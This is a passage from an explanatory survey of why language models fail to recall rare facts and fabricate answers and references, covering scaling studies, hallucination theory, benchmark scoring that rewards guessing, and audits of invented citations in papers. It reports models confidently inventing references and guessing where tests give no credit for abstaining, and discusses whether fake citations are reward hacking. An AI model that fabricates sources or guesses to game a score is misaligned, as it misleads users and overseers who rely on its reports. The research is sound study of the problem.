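where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the public database OpenAlex. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The best fit was $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives 0.58 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.26 on insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria, with 1,331.

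The team fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All were "dense", meaning they use every parameter to process every token. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality across models and topics, and adding the number of works raised this to about 60%. Much of the rest must come from differences in training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

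In the middle of the S-curve, where it is almost straight, the formula also shows how much larger a model must be to offset a topic's rarity. Quality rose by about 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters among the Llama models, and by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in works across all the families. Quality is therefore $3 \times 0.08 = 0.24$ lower for a topic with 1,000 times fewer works. Offsetting this takes $0.24/0.224 \approx 1.07$ tenfold increases in parameters, or about 12 times as many. Using $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the fitted curve instead gives about 9 times as many.

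This kind of calculation is misleading near the ends of the curve. At the bottom, models produce little more than templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. At the top, there is little left to gain on popular topics, while obscure ones can remain far behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the most of any model of known size in the study. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are far outside the range of the data.

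The references that bigger models recalled correctly were less widely cited. For Llama 3.1, the median was 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. But as in Niimi's test, the models chose the papers themselves, so these medians are weak evidence of how well they answer questions about a specific paper.

In the theory behind the formula, a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. The signal grows with how often the fact appears in training. To derive the formula, Smith and colleagues assume that three separate quantities follow power laws, but they cannot check any of these assumptions individually. They also chose the S-curve for convenience, and the theory does not require it. They state that the data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others. Other theories in which model size and repetition both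 help, with diminishing returns, might well fit about as closely.

### Stored, but out of reach

Interference might erase a fact or only make it harder to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see which happens. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the missing detail when given the passage leading up to it. It counted as recalling the fact if it could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say both where Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

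The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without first writing out reasoning. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Both recall figures are percentages of the stored facts.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
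|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

This agrees with the test in which GPT-4o recognised far more author lists than it could produce. But the definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but had to answer all four questions correctly for it to count as recalled. Facts from seldom-visited Wikipedia pages are also less rare than lemmas from preprints, so these results don't show that the strongest models have stored 95% of the mathematical literature.

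Questions that reversed the order of the original text were harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed that order and 74% when it reversed it. Most models, however, did at least as well on reversed questions when they could choose the answer from a list. The difficulty with reversed questions could matter in mathematics, where a paper states a theorem's hypotheses and then its conclusion, but a person looking for a theorem often starts from the conclusion.

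The last step of producing an answer, choosing the next token, can also lose a fact. Many programs choose only from the most probable candidates, and Badhe and colleagues point out that the right token for a rare fact may not be among them.

When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. To find out why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This alone raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model seems to use the extra computation even when the words mean nothing, though on the first set results got worse once the filler was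 longer than about 2,000 tokens.

Meaningful reasoning helped more, because writing down related facts can help the model recall the one it needs. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but it got the answer right after listing the earlier kings. A made-up fact in the reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, 41% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions account for part of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

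Reasoning does not always help. It helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Gekhman and colleagues' tests, but when Smith and colleagues asked that model for references, its quality score fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with reasoning turned on. The 14-billion-parameter version also did worse with reasoning, while the smallest version did better. The settings differed in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the cause. Generating a chain of related facts may also help a model recall a single name more than a full reference with authors, year and journal.

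Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. They do better on quiz questions when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewards correct answers can improve this reasoning. Current models may therefore be able to get somewhat better at recall without storing anything new.

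### Teaching rare facts by rewording them

If variety makes facts usable, developers could create it by having a model rewrite rare documents before training. The rewrites take up almost none of the trained model's capacity: when Allen-Zhu and Li had LLaMA 2 write 40 versions of each biography, models stored nearly as many bits per parameter as before. The rewriting model can be small because the documents supply the facts. Even putting the same six sentences in five random orders instead of one raised accuracy from 4.4% to 70%. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the original training also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half with only one biography per person.

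The main expense is training. Teaching a model about 10 million imaginary people, with 1,000 exposures per fact, took 64 Nvidia A100 chips eight and a half days, though the facts amount to only about 60 megabytes of information. For mathematics, if each of the 9.2 million statements takes about 100 tokens, 1,000 exposures would come to roughly 900 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train an 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention. A large company could afford to do this training and to generate the 40 rewordings of each statement, about 37 billion tokens of new text, that would each be repeated 25 times.

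Keeping the rewordings correct may be harder. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the 40 versions sometimes contained invented details, which did little harm in biographies as long as the six facts remained. But if the rewriting model drops one of a theorem's hypotheses, training may repeat a false statement 25 times. Shuffling the sentences is also risky when one defines a symbol that the next uses. Someone would have to check that each rewording still means the same as the original, about 370 million statements for the whole collection.

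## Why a model answers confidently when it does not know

Missing knowledge explains why a model gets a rare fact wrong, but not why it gives an answer at all. Someone who has forgotten a theorem can say so. Language models often don't, even when the prompt invites them to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. ("Hallucination" is the common word for a plausible falsehood from a model, which is close to what fabrication means here.)

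Kalai and colleagues trace confident wrong answers to both stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, which usually states facts instead of admitting ignorance. Post-training should correct this, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why good imitation includes guessing

Suppose a training text gives birthdays in ten places. Four of them give Einstein's and three give Marie Curie's, while Ahmed, Brown and Chen get one mention each. We can estimate how likely the next birthday is to belong to someone new by removing each mention in turn and checking whether the other nine include the same person. They do for every mention of Einstein or Curie, but not for Ahmed, Brown or Chen. So three of the ten mentions would have been new to someone who had read only the other nine, and the chance that an eleventh mention is new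 should also be about 30%.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Kalai and colleagues use it to define the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of training examples. In the example, three of the five people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 30%, not 60%, because the total counts mentions rather than people.

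Suppose a model imitates this kind of text well. In about 30% of the places where a birthday comes next, the model has never seen that person's birthday. It still gives a date, because real text gives one there. Nothing about a name indicates the birthday, so the model can do no better than assign equal probability to all 365 dates. The program then draws one of them, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The overall error rate is $0.3 \times 364/365$, or just under 30%.

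The simplest reason why wrong answers sound as confident as right ones is probably that the wording does not show the model's uncertainty. A model can write "Chen was born on 7 March" whether it gave that date a probability of 99% or of 1 in 365, and most readers never see the probabilities.

### From judging answers to generating them

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing two tasks, generating a valid response and judging whether a given response is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid responses and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The judging test draws half of its examples from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise as rejecting it.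 Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model accepts an error. The test includes each error with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model generates this one with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. Suppose instead that the model rejects valid responses that are common in the training text. If it imitates the text well, it must give the responses it rejects as much total probability as the text does. It gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the valid ones can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total. The rest must go to errors.

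The correction $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total the training distribution gives to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues treat a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration. They argue that pretraining should make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave these responses too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the training penalty.

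For someone whose birthday does not appear in the model's training data, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 rejects every response, including both valid ones. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. It accepts nothing, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is $1 - 2/364 \approx 0.995$, and the true error rate is $364/365 \approx 0.997$.

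A model that always says "I don't know" about this person never makes an error. It still rejects the right date, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is still 1/2. But it gives all its probability to a response that never appears in this example's training text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows for a model that makes no errors, as long as it imitates the training text badly.

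For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues connect this bound to the singleton rate. A fact is arbitrary in their sense if the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections are small only for very large samples, though. With a million examples and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed error rate is about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%. With ten thousand, the bound is below zero.

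The bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is roughly the singleton rate. It memorises every answer in its training text and guesses evenly on everything else.

The link between hallucination and Good–Turing estimation comes from an earlier theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That theorem covered models that generate statements unprompted, and it did not include "I don't know" as a possible response. The later paper adds both questions and the option to abstain.

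### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows this share to rise more slowly than the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

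The theorem also implies that a model can make fewer errors if it is less well calibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In T5-small, this cut hallucination by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same as just before the repetition began. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

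Repetition probably helps because the model then generates more of the facts it has learned well. That is useful when the prompt leaves the topic open, but it would do little for someone who asks about a particular obscure lemma.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate. One such statistic is the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. It is presumably high for theorems, since most get little discussion outside the paper that proves them. But a strong model can derive some theorems, so they are not arbitrary facts like birthdays.

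Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors caused by missing facts from failures to work something out, which they attribute to a poor model. Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can remove errors like this without new facts.

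### How tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers could train a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance earns more than abstaining.

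Subtracting points for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the tester wants an answer only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If $t$ is this threshold, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$, which is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ points on average. Abstaining always scores 0, so the model does better to abstain. The table gives the average score for answering at different levels of confidence.

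| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.)

Some exams for people already work this way, including the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, but most tests for language models do not. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including two collections of mathematics problems, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses. The same pressure may favour giving a confident wrong proof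 or an invented reference over admitting ignorance.

Scoring models only on accuracy can rank one that guesses above one that abstains and makes far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

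*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), proposes that tests state the scoring rule in each question so that a model can decide whether to guess. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, even though the instructions stated that threshold.

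They also tested a simple remedy. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring this looked like a step backwards, because it reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. When the questions stated the scoring rule, it improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

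More recent models still differ widely in how often they abstain. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest score of the three on a general index of ability, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at abstaining. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their rates may differ.

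### Features for familiar names

A model can abstain at the right times only if some internal signal distinguishes the facts it can recall correctly from those it can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. The study covered basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active mainly for known entities, and others mainly for unknown ones.

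Artificially strengthening an unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model decline almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening a known-entity feature made it less likely to decline, and it made up facts about a player who did not exist.

Such a mechanism misfired in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default in its conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar and the model declined to answer. But when a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name features were active, though weakly, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline. The familiar name was apparently enough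 to make the model answer, even without reliable information about his papers.

These experiments show that the features can control abstention, but not that they normally do. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment and found the same strong effect, with abstention on unknown entities rising from 33% to 79%. But the intervention pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When they set it to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. They also copied natural feature values from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in abstention for the unknown-entity feature and 5% for the known-entity one, and neither effect was clearly different from zero.

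A broader measure of familiarity did better in one model. Che and Li took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities, and copied each question's position along that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer. Removing the direction eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Familiarity therefore probably affects whether a model answers, but no single feature found so far fully controls it.

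Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for a token that would begin an abstention. The difference usually separated the two kinds of question, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

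A small share of each model's components, typically about 5%, accounted for the decision whether to answer. Those in earlier layers tended to make an answer more likely. Others in later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough to change the outcome. A small classifier that read these components was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use information they already have. However, their unanswerable questions had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. A question about an obscure lemma does have an answer, and a model may have a weaker signal that it lacks that answer.

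### Familiar words, unfamiliar theorem

Specialised questions may be especially likely to cause this kind of misfire. A question about an unknown basketball player contains an unfamiliar name, but a question about an obscure lemma may be a rare combination of familiar terms, such as "Noetherian ring", "flat module" and "finitely generated". If familiar terms suppress abstention, the model will tend to answer even though it has never seen the result. A famous mathematician's name in the question could make this worse, as Karpathy's name did.

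This is an inference from experiments on people, films and songs, since none of these studies tested theorems. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a loosely related study from HZI, a German centre for infection research, tested models on invented species of bacteria. The invented names look genuine because scientific names follow a regular Latin pattern. Some models consistently claimed to know about these species, while others recognised them as fictional, so a familiar form can mislead some models but not all.

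Even without a familiarity feature, a model could answer confidently because it imitates how mathematicians write. In papers and textbooks, they state theorems flatly and rarely admit to having forgotten a hypothesis. One could test the two explanations by asking the model about common and rare theorems that use the same vocabulary and comparing how often it abstains.

The name a question uses can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Che and Li asked Gemma the same questions using either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. The same could happen with theorems, since many have several names and some have none.

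### Fine-tuning on new facts

Teaching a model new facts after pretraining can make it fabricate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman, Yona and others in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination, then increased it. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 study by Kang and others in which unfamiliar fine-tuning examples also increased hallucination.

A likely explanation is that these examples teach the model to guess as well as teaching it facts. If the answer to a training question is not in the model's weights, the model can match it only by producing a specific claim it has no basis for. After enough examples, it may do this for other questions too. Fine-tuning a model on questions about thousands of obscure lemmas therefore risks making it less likely to answer "I don't know" when asked about a lemma it hasn't learned. Adding unfamiliar questions with "I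 don't know" as the expected answer might counter this, but the trainer would first have to find out which answers the model hasn't learned.

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text is not enough to stop a model from answering confidently when it does not know. A person who writes "I don't know" is describing a gap in their own knowledge, and the model may have different gaps. Kalai and colleagues' theorem holds even when the training text contains many such admissions.

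### Does the theorem make fabrication unavoidable?

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* leaves open whether further training could stop a model from fabricating, although the title suggests that it could not. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. To show that it is otherwise avoidable, they describe a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucination is not inevitable.

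Some of the confusion arises because "calibrated" has two meanings. In ordinary use, a model is well calibrated if it is right about 30% of the time when it is 30% confident. It could decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 75% and still be well calibrated. In the theorem, calibration means matching the probabilities of the training text. A model that abstains where the text would give a date is not calibrated in this second sense, but it should still abstain if it does not know the date. Post-training can also damage calibration in the ordinary sense. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

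*Innovation* (2026) raises a more technical objection to Kalai and Vempala's bound. Under the bound's weaker assumptions, it no longer constrains the hallucination rate once the training set is large enough relative to the number of plausible unseen statements. A stronger assumption about how probable the unseen facts are removes this problem, but real text may not satisfy it. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that it does so at a particular rate. The second claim is harder to apply. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship between the singleton rate and hallucination varied so much between models and datasets that they used the theorem only as a qualitative guide. The singleton rate is therefore better for predicting which kinds of question are likely to produce errors than for predicting how often a particular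 chatbot will be wrong.

There is less direct evidence for the argument about scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The later SimpleQA experiment shows that a different scoring rule makes a cautious method look better, but not that companies would train their models differently as a result. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also suggests that popular benchmarks alone do not determine how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, since the two models' developers compete on many of the same ones.

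A model that declines every hard question is safe but useless, and a mathematician may prefer an uncertain lead to no answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can instead hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. If it has only partly learned a theorem, it could give the conclusion and flag the hypotheses as uncertain, so that the user would know what to look up.

Access to search would fill many of the gaps in a model's knowledge, but it would not change how tests are scored. If a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for saying so, the model still scores higher by guessing.

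## Invented references and how common they are

Researchers have counted invented references more thoroughly than any other kind of fabrication, both in model output and in published work, because anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a paper exists. Refuting a false theorem may take an expert hours.

### How a model puts a reference together

While working on a research problem, one model cited a paper that does not exist, "J. Winkelmann, On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic". Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) list it as a fake in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*. Jörg Winkelmann is a real mathematician who studies complex manifolds, and geometers do ask whether the Koras–Russell cubic is holomorphically equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional complex space. Because a model writes token by token, each part of a reference only has to fit the parts before it. The topic suggests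 an author, the two together suggest a title, and the title suggests a journal and a year.

Invented references in published papers look much the same. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of the computing education literature, found one that credited a 2023 paper to several prominent scholars in the field. None of them wrote it, and they published nothing together that year.

Fabricated references tend to have fewer authors than real ones. They averaged 1.81 authors in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which checked 69,557 citations from ten models. Keeping only the citations that three or more models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, so different models seem to invent different papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely reproduced fabrications already circulating in the literature,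 so most fakes are apparently made up rather than memorised. Agreement between models is less useful for specialised results, though, because models will probably agree only on papers they have all learned.

How common invented references are depends on how much of a reference has to be wrong for it to count as invented. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* collected 2,736 references on 70 orthopaedic recommendations. It found that 7.1% were fabricated, but only 49.3% were correct in every detail. A reference can also point to a missing part of a real source, such as "Theorem 7.4" of a paper whose last theorem is 7.3. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, 3,606 of the 19,815 invented citations named a real law but a section it does not have. The other 16,209 named a law that was not in the statute book.

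Language models sometimes credit a real paper with a claim it does not make. DeepMind's model, for example, cited the 1976 Galambos paper for a result that the paper does not contain. A catalogue search cannot detect this error. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider it both more common and harder to detect than an invented paper. The counts below do not include it.

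### References in mathematical reasoning

Son and colleagues collected 14,056 research-level problems, most of them unsolved, from papers and lists of open problems. They gave 90 of these to each of eight open-weight models, without internet access, and examined the 720 reasoning traces, the text the models wrote while working. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, picked out anything that looked like a reference. An agent with web search then discarded false alarms, such as the names of theorems, and searched several times for each remaining source. It judged 3,492 of 19,864 mentions (17.6%) to be fake. At least one fake appeared in 54% of the traces.

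The eight models form four pairs, each with an older model from 2025 and a newer one from 2026.

| Older → newer model | Mentions per trace | Fakes per trace | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

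In every pair, the newer model produced more invented references per trace, mainly because it cited much more. The newer models were not consistently less reliable per mention, and across all four pairs combined, the share of invented references fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%.

These figures could be too high or too low. The agent checking the references may fail to find a real source, because old proceedings, theses and lecture notes are often missing from the web, and specialised mathematics relies on them more than most fields do. It may also count a real paper as fake if the model got the title partly wrong. But a real paper cited for a theorem it does not contain passes the check. The figures also come from reasoning traces, and a model may drop a doubtful reference before it writes its final answer.

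Son and colleagues suggest that the newer models cite more because developers trained them with search tools and rewarded them for supporting claims with sources. Without the tools, the models may keep citing and invent what they would normally look up. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the model generations also differ in size and training data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes a better test of whether training rewards fabrication. The test follows the same base model through successive stages of training, and compares questions whose correct citation is real but obscure with questions that have no correct citation. If models fabricate only because they cannot recall a source, they should behave similarly on both.

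How often a model invents references depends heavily on its instructions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for them, and concluded that asking for citations causes the fabrication. That does not seem to hold for research mathematics, where the task was to solve a problem and 87% of the traces still mentioned a source. Son and colleagues tested an instruction to attempt the original problem and say which steps remained unresolved. When they added it to the prompts for 500 problems, the share of one Qwen3 model's responses with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%. Without the instruction, 22% of responses did not attempt the problem, and many of these presumably surveyed the literature instead.

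### Do the newest models still do it?

The strongest models now invent far fewer references on ordinary topics. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). Fabricated citations were rare, though some models still produced them.

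The best models in *NitiBench+* also almost never invented a section of law, even when answering from memory. When models had a search tool, how often they invented sections depended on whether they used it. All 13 proprietary models had invention rates at or near zero, while Qwen3-8B, which rarely or never searched, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

These results do not contradict the ones from research mathematics, because Son and colleagues tested open models without a search tool on problems whose literature is mostly obscure. A frontier model would probably do better on the same problems, but we can't tell how much better from tests on literature reviews and Thai law.

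### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues looked for invented references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). They used a 10% sample of recent papers from PubMed Central.

The team first searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed references that were probably not to academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the team looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted any that had a clear match or that several papers had cited.

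Some real works still fail to match, so Zhao and colleagues did not label individual references as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they attributed any excess over its level before ChatGPT to language models. By August 2025, that excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% (about one in 52) on SSRN.

The estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data end in August and the team assumed that the trends continued until December. Almost two-thirds of the estimate for August comes from PubMed Central.

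The method probably misses many fakes. It checks only titles, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may overlook invented references in heavily mathematical papers and in fields where reference lists omit titles. It also becomes less reliable as fakes spread, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries lead to no real publication. If several authors copy the same invented reference, the audit may count it as real. The method could also overcount fakes, since it would treat anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 as invention.

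Rates of invented references were highest in social science and computer science. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing tended to have more of them (correlation 0.44). Most of the affected papers had only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small fraction (up to 10%) unmatched rose by 3.6 points. This looks more like many authors failing to check a few AI-suggested references than a few authors generating whole papers.

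Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references. On arXiv, the last author of a paper with invented references, often the senior one, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. In PubMed Central the gap was 27%. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in yearly output, so the people most likely to include invented references were also publishing much more than before.

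The invented references tended to name people who were already prominent. Their author names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any actual researcher, but the researchers who did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. One would expect this if a model fills the author field with names it has seen often, just as it recalls author names best for highly cited papers.

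The real references in the affected papers were also skewed towards prominent scholars. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI recommendations are having a wider effect on who gets credit. However, inexperienced authors might cite famous work more often anyway, and the comparison papers were matched on date, field and length of reference list, but not on the authors' experience.

### The Lancet letter

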